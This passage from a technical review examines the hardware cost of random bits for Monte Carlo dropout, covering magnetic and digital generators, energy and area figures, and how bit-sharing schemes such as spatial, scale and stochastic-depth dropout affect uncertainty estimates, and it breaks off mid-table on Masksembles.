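The layer from *Spatial-SpinDrop* described earlier has 3 × 3 kernels, 256 input channels and 512 output channels. If its feature maps are 8 × 8 and zero-padded so that the window covers all 64 positions, element-wise dropout on the input needs one bit per value, or 256 × 64 = 16,384 bits per pass. If the hardware draws new bits for every value under the window at each position, it needs 3 × 3 × 256 = 2,304 bits per position, or 2,304 × 64 = 147,456 per pass. Spatial dropout needs one bit per input map, or 256 in total, scale dropout needs one for the layer, and affine dropout needs two for the layer's normalization.

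| Scheme | Bits per pass | Bits for 20 passes | Possible masks for the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise, redrawn at each window | 147,456 | 2,949,120 | up to 2^147,456 |
| Element-wise | 16,384 | 327,680 | 2^16,384 |
| Spatial | 256 | 5,120 | 2^256 |
| Affine | 2 | 40 | 4 |
| Scale | 1 | 20 | 2 |

The total number of possible masks is the product of the numbers for each layer. Five layers have 2^5 = 32 masks with scale dropout and 4^5 = 1,024 with affine dropout. With 20 layers, scale dropout has about a million. For five layers with scale dropout and p = 0.5, twenty random passes use only about 15 different masks on average, so about five passes repeat an earlier mask. Running each of the 32 masks once and weighting the results by their probabilities would give the exact average without random numbers. Element-wise dropout has so many masks that two passes will practically never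 share one.

All these schemes still need T passes. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2026) gives formulas for how precise the estimates from T passes are. If single passes have variance μ₂, the average of T passes has variance μ₂/T. For roughly normal outputs, the estimate of μ₂ has variance 2μ₂²/(T − 1), so its typical error is 32% of the true value with 20 passes and 14% with 100.

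In *Scale-Dropout*, Ahmed and colleagues found that, on the same VGG network, accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off after 20 to 50 passes with scale dropout but only after 200 with MC dropout. They count this as a tenfold reduction in computation, but it applies to accuracy, not to the precision of the spread.

### Trading area for time

Each generator in these designs takes 15 nanoseconds (ns) to produce a bit. A single generator would need about 0.25 milliseconds to produce the 16,384 bits that element-wise dropout uses per pass, or 4.9 milliseconds for 20 passes. With 256 generators, each produces 64 bits, and the wait per pass falls to just under a microsecond. With 16,384 generators, the wait is 15 ns. The energy stays roughly the same because the number of bits does not change.

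Running the T passes at once involves the same trade-off. Katti, Ruah and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes2IMC*, note that parallel passes require several copies of the hardware. Twenty copies take up twenty times the area of one, and each needs its own random bits.

Katti and colleagues' own chip design runs the passes one after another and randomizes the weights instead of the units. Their test network has 14 million parameters, so each pass needs millions of random values. The design gets them from phase-change memory, which stores values in a partly crystalline, partly disordered material whose conductance is naturally noisy. Reading noisy cells together with the stored weights yields random weights without a separate generator for each. A design can therefore save resources by using very few for each draw, as well as by needing fewer draws.

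### Magnetic tunnel junctions as random-bit sources

Ahmed and colleagues generate their random bits with magnetic tunnel junctions. Each junction has two magnetic layers separated by a thin insulator. The reference layer's magnetization is fixed, but a current can reverse the free layer's. The junction's resistance is low when the two magnetizations point the same way and high when they point in opposite directions, so it can store one bit, as it does in magnetic memory chips.

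To store a bit reliably, the current has to be strong enough to switch the junction every time. A weaker pulse switches it only sometimes, and this makes the junction a source of randomness. For a pulse of length t, the probability of switching is

P(switch) = 1 − exp(−t/τ), with τ = τ₀ exp{ (ΔE / k_BΘ) · [1 − 2(I/I_c)(π/2 − I/I_c)] }.

Here ΔE measures how stable the magnetization is, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, Θ is the temperature, I is the current, I_c is the critical current at absolute zero and τ₀ is a constant with units of time. A 10 ns pulse switches the junction with probability 0.5 if τ is 14.4 ns and 0.2 if τ is 44.8 ns. The designer sets the drop probability by choosing the current.

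Generating a bit takes three steps:

1. A "SET" pulse of 10 ns tries to switch the junction.
2. A sense amplifier compares the junction's resistance with a reference that lies between the high and low values. The result is the random bit.
3. A "RESET" pulse of 5 ns returns the junction to its starting state.

The two pulses together take 15 ns per bit. Ahmed and colleagues note in *Spatial-SpinDrop* that a higher write voltage would shorten this time.

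Current and temperature appear in an exponent in the formula for the drop probability, so small deviations in either change the probability. Ahmed and colleagues expect manufacturing and operating conditions to shift it by 3% to 10%. When they simulated scale dropout with up to three times the expected variation, accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by at most 0.26 percentage points. The test did not cover the uncertainty estimates. A generator that serves several layers with different drop probabilities must also change its current between layers.

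The generators for element-wise and spatial dropout pass the switching current through the junction (spin-transfer torque). The generator for scale dropout instead passes it through a strip of heavy metal under the junction (spin-orbit torque), which keeps the write path separate from the read path.

### SpinDrop and its problem with overlapping windows

SpinDrop, published in 2022 and extended in 2023, was the group's first design to combine these generators with a memory array of the same technology. Strong pulses store the binary weights, and weaker ones produce the dropout bits. According to *SpinDrop*, a summary by Spintec, the Grenoble laboratory that took part, the memory cells can stay as they are in ordinary magnetic memory, and only the circuits around the array change.

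Each binary weight occupies two cells in opposite states, so each input to the array drives a pair of rows. SpinDrop attaches one random-bit generator to each pair. When the bit indicates a drop, the circuit leaves the pair inactive and the input adds nothing to any column. In a fully connected layer, this is ordinary element-wise dropout, because each unit enters the array once per pass and needs one bit.

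The inputs to a convolutional layer enter the array one window at a time. In the example layer, each window holds 2,304 values, which enter together. When the window moves one step, two thirds of its values were also in the previous window, but SpinDrop draws new bits for all of them. A value away from the edge of its map falls under nine windows per pass, so it receives nine independent bits.

At the drop probability used in *Spatial-SpinDrop*, p = 0.15, all nine bits agree about 23% of the time (0.85⁹ + 0.15⁹). So in a single pass, roughly three quarters of these values are present for some outputs and absent for others. The pass then no longer corresponds to the single thinned network with shared weights that the Bayesian derivation assumes.

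Ahmed and colleagues describe this inconsistency as a flaw of their earlier design. They write that an ideal circuit would draw bits only for values that are new to the window, but that having to track the window's position could make the circuit complicated. Some array layouts add to the difficulty because they spread each kernel over nine smaller arrays instead of unrolling it into a column, so the nine values from one feature map arrive at different places. Ahmed and colleagues favor spatial dropout partly because it avoids this tracking. The circuit draws one bit per feature map at the first window and holds it for the other 63.

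### Published area and power

Ahmed and colleagues compare the generators that the three magnetic designs need for the example layer:

| Design | Generators | Area (µm²) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpinDrop | 2,304 | 79,833.6 | 51.84 |
| Spatial dropout | 256 | 8,870.4 | 5.76 |
| Scale dropout | 1 | 34.65 | 0.0225 |

Each row is the area and power of one generator multiplied by the number of generators, so the table gives no evidence about efficiency beyond that number. It also assumes that each design builds all its generators instead of reusing a few. With the same area and power per generator, affine dropout would take 69.3 µm² and 0.045 mW with two generators, or half that if one generator produces both bits one after the other.

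The number of generators also depends on where the network applies dropout. If it applies dropout only between the convolutional layers and the classifier, and first averages each of the 512 feature maps to a single number, SpinDrop and spatial dropout both need 512 generators. Without the averaging, SpinDrop needs 4,608 generators and 103.68 mW in the published comparison, while spatial dropout still needs 512 generators and 11.52 mW. Scale dropout needs one generator in either case.

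The same paper gives an area of 0.401 mm² for a LeNet-5 network with ten memory arrays of 256 × 256 cells. The example layer would fill at least 18 such arrays, or about 0.72 mm² at the same average area per array. SpinDrop's generators, at 79,834 µm² (about 0.08 mm²), would add about a tenth to that, which is noticeable but feasible on a chip.

Scale dropout can use one random number generator for a whole network because the layers run one after another, but the energy estimate for LeNet-5 is based on ten generators, one for each array.

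### How much energy does a random bit take?

Published figures for the energy used by the random number generator are inconsistent. A generator that draws 0.0225 mW for 15 ns uses 0.34 picojoules (pJ), but the table of component energies in *Scale-Dropout* lists 3.80 pJ for the generator, about eleven times as much.

One possible explanation is the change of device. *Scale-Dropout* gives the same area and power per generator as *Spatial-SpinDrop*, although the two papers use different kinds of junction. The power figure may have been carried over from the older design, while 3.80 pJ describes the newer one. Alternatively, 3.80 pJ may be the total for the ten generators in the LeNet-5 estimate, in which case each would use 0.38 pJ, close to the lower figure. The paper does not confirm either explanation.

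The difference affects how much the variants save. For the example layer and ten passes, the number that Ahmed and colleagues use for their energy estimates, the random bits would cost (in nanojoules, nJ):

| Scheme | Bits in 10 passes | At 0.34 pJ per bit | At 3.80 pJ per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Element-wise, redrawn at each window | 1,474,560 | 498 | 5,603 |
| Element-wise | 163,840 | 55 | 623 |
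| Spatial | 2,560 | 0.9 | 9.7 |
| Affine | 20 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| Scale | 10 | 0.003 | 0.04 |

For comparison, their estimate for an entire VGG network with scale dropout is 290 nJ per image. Redrawing the mask at each window would use more energy than that for this one layer, at either figure. Element-wise dropout without redrawing would add a fifth to the total at the lower figure and more than double it at the higher one. Spatial dropout would add about 3% at most for each such layer. Using a single bit per feature map therefore achieves almost all the energy savings possible from sharing bits. Going from 256 bits to one saves little more energy, though it does save area.

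### Digital generators

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user can reconfigure, usually produce dropout bits with a linear-feedback shift register, a chain of N one-bit registers. At each clock tick, the bits shift by one place and a simple combination of some of them enters the first register. The output looks random but repeats after at most 2^N − 1 steps.

*High-Performance FPGA-based Accelerator for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) uses such registers to draw one bit per output filter, a form of spatial dropout. The example layer would need 512 bits per pass. A single register chain produces zeros and ones about equally often, so p = 0.25 takes two chains and an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both inputs are 1. Three chains would give 0.125. Another circuit collects the bits for filters that the chip processes together, and a queue stores them until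 they are used.

The length of the chain can limit the number of masks. The contents of the registers determine every later bit, so a chain of eight registers can start only 255 different sequences. It would produce at most 255 masks for a layer that has 2^512 possible masks. Twenty registers raise the limit to about a million with very little extra hardware.

Time is also easy to save, because the random bits do not depend on the input. *Optimizing Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks on an FPGA-based Accelerator* (2021) describes a design that draws the bits for a layer before the layer runs, so this step overlaps with other computation and adds no delay. The design saves memory by storing the bits for only one input at a time.

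Random bits can also come from ordinary static memory (SRAM). *MC-CIM* (Shukla, Nasrin and colleagues, 2021) builds the generator from two connected inverters that stay balanced between 0 and 1 until electrical noise tips them towards one value. Small differences between transistors can bias such a circuit so strongly that its output is hardly random. Connecting it to idle memory columns, whose leakage currents average out these differences, reduced the standard deviation of the bit probability from 0.35 to 0.058.

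Shukla and colleagues use fewer generators than inputs. Their array takes 2(n − 1) clock ticks to process n-bit inputs and weights, so an array with m columns needs m/[2(n − 1)] random bits per tick. For 31 columns and 6-bit numbers, this is 3.1 bits per tick, so four generators are enough. The generators produce the bits for the next input while the array processes the current one.

The simulated array, with 16 rows and 31 columns, uses 32 pJ for 30 passes with its generators running. That is about 1.1 pJ per pass for the whole array, less than a third of the 3.80 pJ listed for a single magnetic bit. The comparison is loose because the figures are based on different manufacturing processes and include different components, but it suggests that magnetic generators do not necessarily use less energy.

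Shukla and colleagues also tested how unbiased the bits need to be. For a network that estimates a drone's position from camera images, they drew the drop probability at random around 0.5. The uncertainty still correlated reasonably well with the actual error when the standard deviation was about 0.22, but the correlation fell when they widened the distribution further. The highest correlation was only about 0.31, so the test shows tolerance to biased bits in an uncertainty estimate that was only a moderate guide to the error.

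### When the passes cost more than the bits

*When Monte-Carlo Dropout Meets Multi-Exit* (2023), which concerns FPGAs, attributes the overhead of MC dropout to two sources, the dropout layers themselves and running the network many times. Which source is larger depends on how much arithmetic the network does per random number.

In the example layer, each input value enters 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 multiplications. Element-wise dropout therefore needs one random bit for every 4,608 products, and 20 passes through the layer take about 1.5 billion products. On an ordinary processor that multiplies 32-bit numbers, the random bits use a small part of the total energy. Their share is larger in binary computation-in-memory because the products use much less energy. *Scale-Dropout* lists 0.65 pJ for reading the memory array, against the disputed 3.80 pJ for a random bit.

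Generating random numbers can take a lot of computation on conventional hardware too, including graphics processors (GPUs). *Reducing the Cost of Dropout in Flash-Attention by Hiding RNG with GEMM* (Ma, Liu and Krashinsky, 2024) studies dropout in the training of large language models. These models use attention, which computes a score for every pair of positions in a text, and dropout removes some of the scores. In the configuration tested, computing a score takes 128 multiplications and using it takes another 128, so there are only 256 multiplications per random number.

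Dropout there roughly doubled the time for attention and lengthened training by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Nearly all of the added time came from generating the random numbers, since applying a finished mask slowed attention by only 12%. The usual remedy, generating the numbers inside the attention program, removes only 10% to 20% of the generation time because both tasks compete for the part of the processor that issues instructions. Ma and colleagues instead generate the numbers during the large matrix multiplications that come before attention, which depend on other parts of the chip. For a model like Llama 3, this made a block of the network run 1.22 times as fast as with the usual remedy and 1.26 times as fast as when the steps ran in sequence.

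Simplifying the generator helped less. Cutting its internal rounds from seven to three reduced the arithmetic by more than half, but the running time fell only to 67% of what it had been. Generating numbers ahead of use also takes memory. Storing one bit per score for 64 attention heads and a text of 16,384 positions takes about 2 gigabytes per layer, although splitting the work into pieces reduces this.

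The number of random draws grows with the square of the text length, while the work in the matrix multiplications grows with the square of the layer width. For short texts and wide layers, the multiplications take most of the time, so running the generator at the same time saves little. Ma and colleagues measured training, but a forward pass in MC dropout would need the same kind of masks.

### Reusing work and masks across passes

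When the forward passes take up most of the computation, avoiding repeated work saves more than generating fewer random bits. The simplest way is to apply dropout only in the last layers. The layers before the first dropout layer give the same result in every pass, so they have to run only once. With 18 layers that each take the same amount of computation, dropout in the last three and T = 20 passes, the chip runs 15 + 3 × 20 = 75 layers instead of 360. Ahmed and colleagues cite an FPGA accelerator that stores the results of intermediate layers. Restricting dropout to the last layers means that the spread leaves out uncertainty about the early layers.

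Shukla and colleagues reuse work within a dropout layer. If P is the weighted sum from one pass, the next pass only has to correct it:

new P = old P + (contributions of inputs that return) − (contributions of inputs that drop out).

An input switches between kept and dropped across two independent masks with probability 2p(1 − p), which is one half at p = 0.5 and about a quarter at p = 0.15. In an example with 100 passes at p = 0.5, Shukla and colleagues needed about 52% of the usual operations. Reusing the sum from the previous pass requires that the input values stay the same and only the mask changes. If an earlier layer also uses dropout, its random outputs change those values, so the old sum is no longer a valid starting point.

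Shukla and colleagues draw the masks in advance and order them so that consecutive masks differ as little as possible. This is a version of the travelling salesman problem, with masks as cities and the number of differing bits as the distance. In their example, the ordering raised the saving from about half of the operations to about 80%. Because the masks are drawn in advance, the chip needs no random number generators, but it has to store the masks. For 20 passes through the example layer, that takes about 41 kilobytes for element-wise dropout, 640 bytes for spatial dropout and 20 bits for scale dropout. *Hardware-Aware Neural Dropout Search for Reliable Uncertainty Prediction on FPGA* (2024) includes Masksembles, which also uses fixed masks, among the options for its automatic search.

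If the 20 stored masks happen to give too small a spread, they may do so for many images, and testing on more images does not average the error away. Drawing fresh masks for each image makes these errors independent.

Pim and Pryer reuse masks in another way, adapted from multilevel Monte Carlo. That technique runs a coarse, fast simulation many times and then corrects its systematic error with a few runs of a finer, slower one. In their version, the levels are averages over, for example, 4, 8 and 16 passes. Each correction is the difference between a longer average and a shorter one that reuses its first masks, so the shared passes run only once. They measure computation in passes, not random bits, and report a gain over ordinary MC dropout with the same number of passes.

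By Pim and Pryer's formulas, the multilevel method gives noisier estimates than plain averaging for the same number of passes. They note that an average over 4 passes is noisier than one over 16 but has no systematic error. The corrections between levels are therefore zero on average and add only noise. With a budget of 1,000 passes and levels of 4, 8 and 16, the best split gives the estimated mean a variance of 5.8 μ₂/1,000, where μ₂ is the variance of a single pass, compared with μ₂/1,000 for a plain average. For the estimated spread, assuming normal outputs, the multilevel variance is nearly eight times that of the ordinary formula.

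For estimating the mean, averaging all the passes equally is at least as precise as the multilevel method, whatever levels are chosen. Any multilevel estimate is a weighted average of independent passes, and its variance is μ₂ times the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when all the weights are equal. Sharing masks reduces the computation the multilevel method needs, but equal averaging is still simpler.

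## What changes when many units share one random bit

Sharing bits rules out most of the thinned networks that element-wise dropout can produce. The predictions of the remaining networks may differ from each other more or less than before, and their average can also change.

### The same derivation with different masks

In the Bayesian derivation, element-wise dropout draws weight matrices of the form W = M · diag(z), with an independent bit for each column. Sharing bits means dividing the columns into G groups and using a single bit b_g for all the columns in group g. Each draw is still a thinned network, but whole groups are kept or dropped together. Zhang, Dalca and Sabuncu (2019) note in *Confidence Calibration for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Structured Dropout* that sharing bits changes only the approximating distribution q.

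The training objective keeps its form when units share a bit. One random mask still gives an unbiased estimate of the expected loss. The weight-decay term stays the same because each weight still equals its learned value with probability 1 − p and zero otherwise. Scale dropout, which replaces multipliers with ones, needs a different penalty. Only the entropy term changes, from K·H(p) for K separate bits to G·H(p) for G shared bits, and this matters only if training also learns p. A layer with 1,000 inputs in groups of 50 has 20 bits, so the entropy term's pull towards p = 0.5 is 50 times weaker.

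The objections to the derivation apply here too. The divergence from a continuous prior is infinite, and a fixed p keeps the spread from shrinking properly as data accumulate. The derivation also doesn't favour one way of grouping over another. Neither family of distributions contains the other, so either could be closer to the true posterior. Experiments are needed to determine which gives better uncertainty estimates.

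### The spread of a single unit

Suppose that input i contributes cᵢ to a weighted sum when it is present. Let S_g be the total contribution of group g. The output is then y = Σ_g b_g S_g, where each bit is 1 with probability 1 − p. A bit has variance p(1 − p) and the bits are independent, so

Var(y) = p(1 − p) Σ_g S_g².

The mean is (1 − p) Σ cᵢ however one groups the inputs. The variance, by contrast, depends heavily on the grouping. For four inputs and p = 0.5 it is:

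| Contributions | Four separate bits | One bit for each neighbouring pair | One bit for all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sharing a bit can therefore increase the variance or reduce it to zero. The variance also depends on which inputs share a bit. If the first input in the lower row shares a bit with the third, and the second with the fourth, the group totals are 2 and −2 and the variance is 2 instead of 0.

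Expanding S_g² shows why: it gives the squares of the individual contributions, which are also present without sharing, plus a product 2cᵢcⱼ for every pair in the group. Pairs with the same sign increase the variance, and pairs with opposite signs reduce it. If each of the four contributions were randomly 1 or −1, a single shared bit would give a variance of 4 in one case out of eight, 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The average is 1, the same as with separate bits, but the variance now differs greatly from one unit to the next.

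A smaller spread can be an improvement. The contributions 1, −1, 1, −1 resemble those of an edge-detecting kernel on a uniform image patch, where the correct response is zero. Element-wise dropout deletes some of the values and creates edges that are not in the image. Dropping the whole feature map leaves the response at zero, so in this case sharing one random bit removes noise that has little to do with the model's uncertainty.

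The grouping also affects the average prediction when a nonlinear function follows. Suppose the next unit subtracts 2 from the sum and replaces negative results with zero. If all four contributions are 1, its average output is 0.375 with separate bits, 0.5 with pairs and 1 with a single bit, although the average sum is 2 in all three cases.

Sharing a bit also makes different outputs vary together. If one bit controls a whole layer, every weighted sum the layer feeds has only two possible values, and all the sums switch together. With G bits, the sums can vary in at most G independent directions, however many sums there are. A layer with a single bit can therefore represent uncertainty between two patterns of output, but not separate uncertainty about each output.

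The same formula applies when a bit replaces a parameter with a value other than zero. S_g is then the group's contribution in its normal state minus its contribution in its dropped state.

### Counting the networks, and running all of them

The 2^L networks that come from one bit in each of L layers have very unequal probabilities when p is small. For L = 5 and p = 0.2:

| Layers dropped | Number of networks | Probability of each | Total probability |
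|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32.8% | 32.8% |
| 1 | 5 | 8.2% | 41.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| 4 or 5 | 6 | at most 0.13% | 0.7% |

About a third of all passes use the undropped network. Twenty passes include it six or seven times and sample about ten different networks on average, so about half of the passes repeat earlier results.

A device can avoid this repetition by running each of the 32 networks once. If f(m) is the output with mask m and P(m) is the probability of that mask, the exact values are:

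mean = Σ P(m) f(m), variance = Σ P(m) f(m)² − mean².

Running all 32 networks can also take less work than random sampling. In scale dropout, the bit acts after a layer has computed its weighted sums. The first layer therefore computes its sums once, the second twice (once for each state of the first bit), the third four times, and so on. All 32 networks take 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 layer computations, compared with 100 for twenty separate random passes. If the device follows one branch at a time, it stores only one intermediate result per layer.

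The LeNet-5 network in the energy estimate by Ahmed and colleagues also has five layers. Its ten passes take 50 layer computations, so if all layers take about the same amount of work, enumeration would give the exact answer with less work than sampling. Enumeration takes less work than twenty passes for networks of up to seven layers (127 layer computations against 140). For 20 layers, it would take more than a million layer computations, so random sampling is the practical choice.

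### More passes do not make the outputs Gaussian

In their paper on scale dropout, Ahmed and colleagues write that the distribution of each class's output approaches a Gaussian as the number of passes grows. They cite the central limit theorem and show histograms from 1,000 passes through ResNet-18.

The central limit theorem applies to the average of many independent passes, not to the individual outputs. Suppose a network has one random bit that is 0 with probability p = 0.2, and gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 when the bit is 1 and 0.5 when it is 0. A thousand passes will return 0.9 about 800 times and 0.5 about 200 times, and a million passes will return the same two values in about the same proportion. Only the error of the average over T passes becomes roughly Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.16/√T. With L bits, the histogram of outputs converges to at most 2^L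 distinct values.

The histograms for ResNet-18 may still look bell-shaped. Its 18 random bits give 262,144 possible networks, and if many layers each shift the output a little, the total shift can be close to Gaussian. This depends on the number of layers and how their effects combine, so running more passes through a shallow network will not produce a Gaussian shape.

The distinction also affects how one measures uncertainty. The paper gives two formulas for a 95% interval and treats one as an approximation of the other. The first divides the standard deviation of the T outputs by √T, and the second takes percentiles of those outputs. For roughly Gaussian outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1 and T = 100, the first gives about ±0.02 and the second about ±0.2. The first interval measures how precisely the passes estimate the mean output, so it shrinks to zero as T grows, even for inputs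 on which the networks disagree completely. Only the percentile interval, which the experiments use, measures that disagreement.

### Blocks, channels and layers compared

Zhang and colleagues tested whether sharing one random bit among many units improves uncertainty estimates in convolutional networks. They expected it to, because dropping scattered values from a feature map removes little information, so the thinned networks make nearly the same predictions.

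Their argument for wanting more disagreement starts from an identity for averaged predictions:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their mean.

For example, if the correct value is 1 and two members predict 0.6 and 1.0, their average squared error is 0.08. Their mean of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04, and the difference of 0.04 is their diversity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more diversity lowers calibration error if the members stay equally accurate. But their equation also has a term that measures how well the averaged predictions separate the classes. Diversity can change that term too, so better calibration is plausible but not guaranteed.

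The experiment compared four kinds of dropout in residual networks, whose blocks each add a correction F(x) to their input x. Element-wise dropout removed single values, DropBlock removed 3 × 3 squares from the feature maps, and DropChannel, another name for spatial dropout, removed whole maps. DropLayer removed a whole block's correction, so the input passed through unchanged. Each method averaged 30 passes, and the experiment also compared them with a deep ensemble of five separately trained networks. Zhang and colleagues chose each method's p by likelihood on validation data.

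CIFAR-100 is a harder relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the ideal answer, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for NLL, Brier score and ECE. The results with a 152-layer network on CIFAR-100 were:

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | Brier score (× 1,000) | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
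| No dropout at test time | 74.6% | 1.42 | 4.00 | 15.7% |
| Element-wise dropout | 74.7% | 1.15 | 3.63 | 9.3% |
| DropBlock | 75.4% | 1.02 | 3.46 | 5.5% |
| DropChannel | 75.4% | 0.99 | 3.40 | 3.6% |
| DropLayer | 76.2% | 0.98 | 3.32 | 3.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 78.4% | 0.91 | 3.05 | 5.0% |

All three forms of sharing beat element-wise dropout on every measure. The ensemble was even better in accuracy, NLL and Brier score, but DropChannel and DropLayer had lower calibration error.

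The differences were smaller on CIFAR-10 with a 50-layer network. Element-wise dropout had an NLL of 0.212 and DropChannel 0.195, and their ECEs were 1.6% and 0.9%, respectively. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the two methods had almost the same NLL (0.131 and 0.128), and DropLayer's was worse at 0.147. The advantage of sharing therefore grew with the difficulty of the task, though the network's depth also changed. The published error bars come from resampling the test images, so they do not include variation between training runs.

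Diversity among passes explains part of the pattern. With p = 0.1 and five passes on CIFAR-10, agreement between passes was 0.70 for element-wise dropout, 0.62 for DropChannel and 0.51 for DropLayer, where 1 means the passes are right and wrong on exactly the same images. On SVHN, however, the DropLayer passes agreed more than those of element-wise dropout (0.75 against 0.72), and DropLayer still had the lowest calibration error of all the methods, though at a higher p.

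Raising the dropout rate p also increases diversity, but for element-wise dropout on the two CIFAR datasets it reduced accuracy too much. Sharing one random bit among many units produced more disagreement for the same fraction of dropped values.

A further experiment tested whether the uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing which images to label. It started with 2,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10 and repeatedly added labels for the 1,000 images with the most uncertain predictions, until 10,000 were labelled. Accuracy rose by 21.1 percentage points with element-wise dropout and by 25.7 with DropChannel, averaged over five repetitions. This is stronger evidence than a calibration score because the better estimates led to a better choice of images.

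### DropBlock in object detection

DropBlock began as a training method. It draws a random number for every position in a feature map, selects a few positions as centres, and removes a square around each. A value away from the edges is kept only if the square around it contains no centre. Removing 10% of the values with 3 × 3 squares therefore requires each position to have a 1.2% chance of becoming a centre, since 0.988⁹ is about 0.9. With 7 × 7 squares the chance is 0.2%. DropBlock tends to keep or remove neighbouring values together, but it needs many more random draws than removing whole maps does.

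*Monte Carlo DropBlock for Modelling Uncertainty in Object Detection* (Deepshikha, Srijith and colleagues, 2021) keeps DropBlock on at test time and gives it a Bayesian derivation. The derivation assumes that the convolution window moves by its own width at each step and that every dropped square coincides with one window. Removing a square is then the same as setting one copy of the kernel to zero. In most convolutional layers the window moves one position at a time, so a dropped square covers only part of many windows. The paper states that the argument generalizes but works out only the simple case.

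YOLOv5, a fast object detector, was trained on Pascal VOC and tested on COCO, which contains more kinds of objects. Uncertainty was measured by the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ q log q, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy was 0.315 without dropout, 0.350 with MC dropout and 0.390 with MC DropBlock. Higher entropy is desirable on unfamiliar objects, but COCO also contains all 20 Pascal VOC classes, and the comparison does not include entropy on familiar data, so a method that made the detector less certain about everything would also score well.

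On familiar COCO images, most of the improvement in YOLOv4's Brier score came from using DropBlock in training. The score was 0.430 without DropBlock, 0.420 with it in training only, and 0.419 with it in both training and testing.

On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-110 reached 92.1% accuracy without dropout, 92.3% with MC dropout and 93.0% with MC DropBlock. MC DropBlock dropped 7 × 7 squares after the last convolutional layer, where the usual version of this network has 8 × 8 feature maps. A single square could then remove 49 of a map's 64 values, which is close to dropping the whole map.

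### One bit for each residual block

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, provide a more recent test of very coarse sharing. Stochastic depth is the training method behind DropLayer. During a pass, each residual block computes

output = x + b · F(x) / (1 − p),

where the bit b is 0 with probability p. The division keeps the average output of the block at x + F(x). The resulting networks differ in depth.

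The method needs the connection that carries x past the block. Without it, a zero bit would erase everything the network had computed so far. Scale dropout doesn't need this connection because it never sets a layer's output to zero.

Müller and colleagues present stochastic depth as variational inference but concede that the divergence between their discrete distribution and a continuous prior is "ill-posed". They use ordinary weight decay instead and describe the training objective as a practical proxy for the evidence lower bound. Stochastic depth therefore has no stronger Bayesian justification than element-wise dropout.

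They fine-tuned three object detectors on COCO with MC dropout, MC DropBlock or MC stochastic depth. Faster R-CNN proposes regions and then classifies them, while YOLOv8x and the transformer-based RT-DETRx detect objects in one stage. They varied p from 0.01 to 0.25, T from 5 to 20, which layers had dropout, and the confidence threshold for keeping a detection.

Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well the detections match the real objects. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) measures how well the uncertainty separates correct detections from incorrect ones. To compute it, one discards the most uncertain detections step by step and averages the share of the remaining detections that are correct. Higher values are better for both metrics.

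| Detector | Method | mAP | ECE | AUARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | MC dropout | 0.270 | 0.213 | 0.680 |
| Faster R-CNN | MC DropBlock | 0.258 | 0.200 | 0.653 |
| Faster R-CNN | MC stochastic depth | 0.266 | 0.247 | 0.741 |
| YOLOv8x | MC dropout | 0.505 | 0.060 | 0.668 |
| YOLOv8x | MC DropBlock | 0.473 | 0.063 | 0.771 |
| YOLOv8x | MC stochastic depth | 0.496 | 0.035 | 0.778 |
| RT-DETRx | MC dropout | 0.484 | 0.088 | 0.726 |
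| RT-DETRx | MC DropBlock | 0.420 | 0.077 | 0.813 |
| RT-DETRx | MC stochastic depth | 0.463 | 0.073 | 0.784 |

MC dropout was consistently slightly better at detecting objects, but stochastic depth ranked its detections better. Stochastic depth had the best calibration on two detectors and the worst on Faster R-CNN.

These rows show the best setting for each method, which Müller and colleagues selected on the same images they used for the results. The settings also differ between methods. On YOLOv8x, for example, MC dropout acted on the last 15 layers with p = 0.2, and stochastic depth acted on the first 15 with p = 0.05. On Faster R-CNN, the comparison reverses when results are averaged over all workable settings. MC dropout then had the better AUARC for all four placements they compared, and stochastic depth had the better ECE for three.

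The comparison is cleanest on RT-DETRx, because both methods used the last six layers, p = 0.2, 20 passes and the same confidence threshold. Stochastic depth's mAP was 0.021 lower and its AUARC was 0.058 higher. Its ECE was lower, but its Brier score was higher (0.0061 against 0.0051). If each of the six layers had one random bit, only 64 networks were possible, and one could have run them all.

The two methods behaved almost identically on distorted and stylized images such as sketches, cartoons and tattoos. Detection became much worse, with mAP on tattoos about 76% lower for Faster R-CNN and 69% lower for RT-DETRx. Entropy nearly doubled for Faster R-CNN but rose only slightly for the other two detectors. On these data, the choice of detector mattered more than whether each value had its own bit or whole blocks shared one.

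### A fixed set of masks

*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues, 2020) introduced Masksembles, which replaces random masks with a small set of N masks fixed before training. Each training example uses one of these masks, chosen at random. At test time the network runs once with each mask, so prediction takes N passes and no random numbers. Because the same masks recur, the network can adapt to each of them, whereas a network with MC dropout has to work with any combination of units.

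Two settings control the masks. Each has M ones, and a scale S determines how many positions they spread over. The generator starts with N rows of M × S zeros, changes M randomly chosen zeros in each row to ones, and deletes any position that is zero in every row. Two masks have about M/S ones in common, so the overlap divided by the union is

(M/S) / (2M − M/S) = 1 / (2S − 1).

S = 1 makes all masks identical, S = 2 gives an overlap of one third, and a very large S gives nearly separate networks, as in a deep ensemble. With a moderate S and a very large N, the method behaves like MC dropout with p = 1 − 1/S. Masks can also act on whole feature maps.

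Durasov and colleagues compared the methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50 and four passes or four ensemble members. All the networks had the same size, except that the ensemble had four of them:

| Method | Overlap of masks | Accuracy | ECE | Training time |
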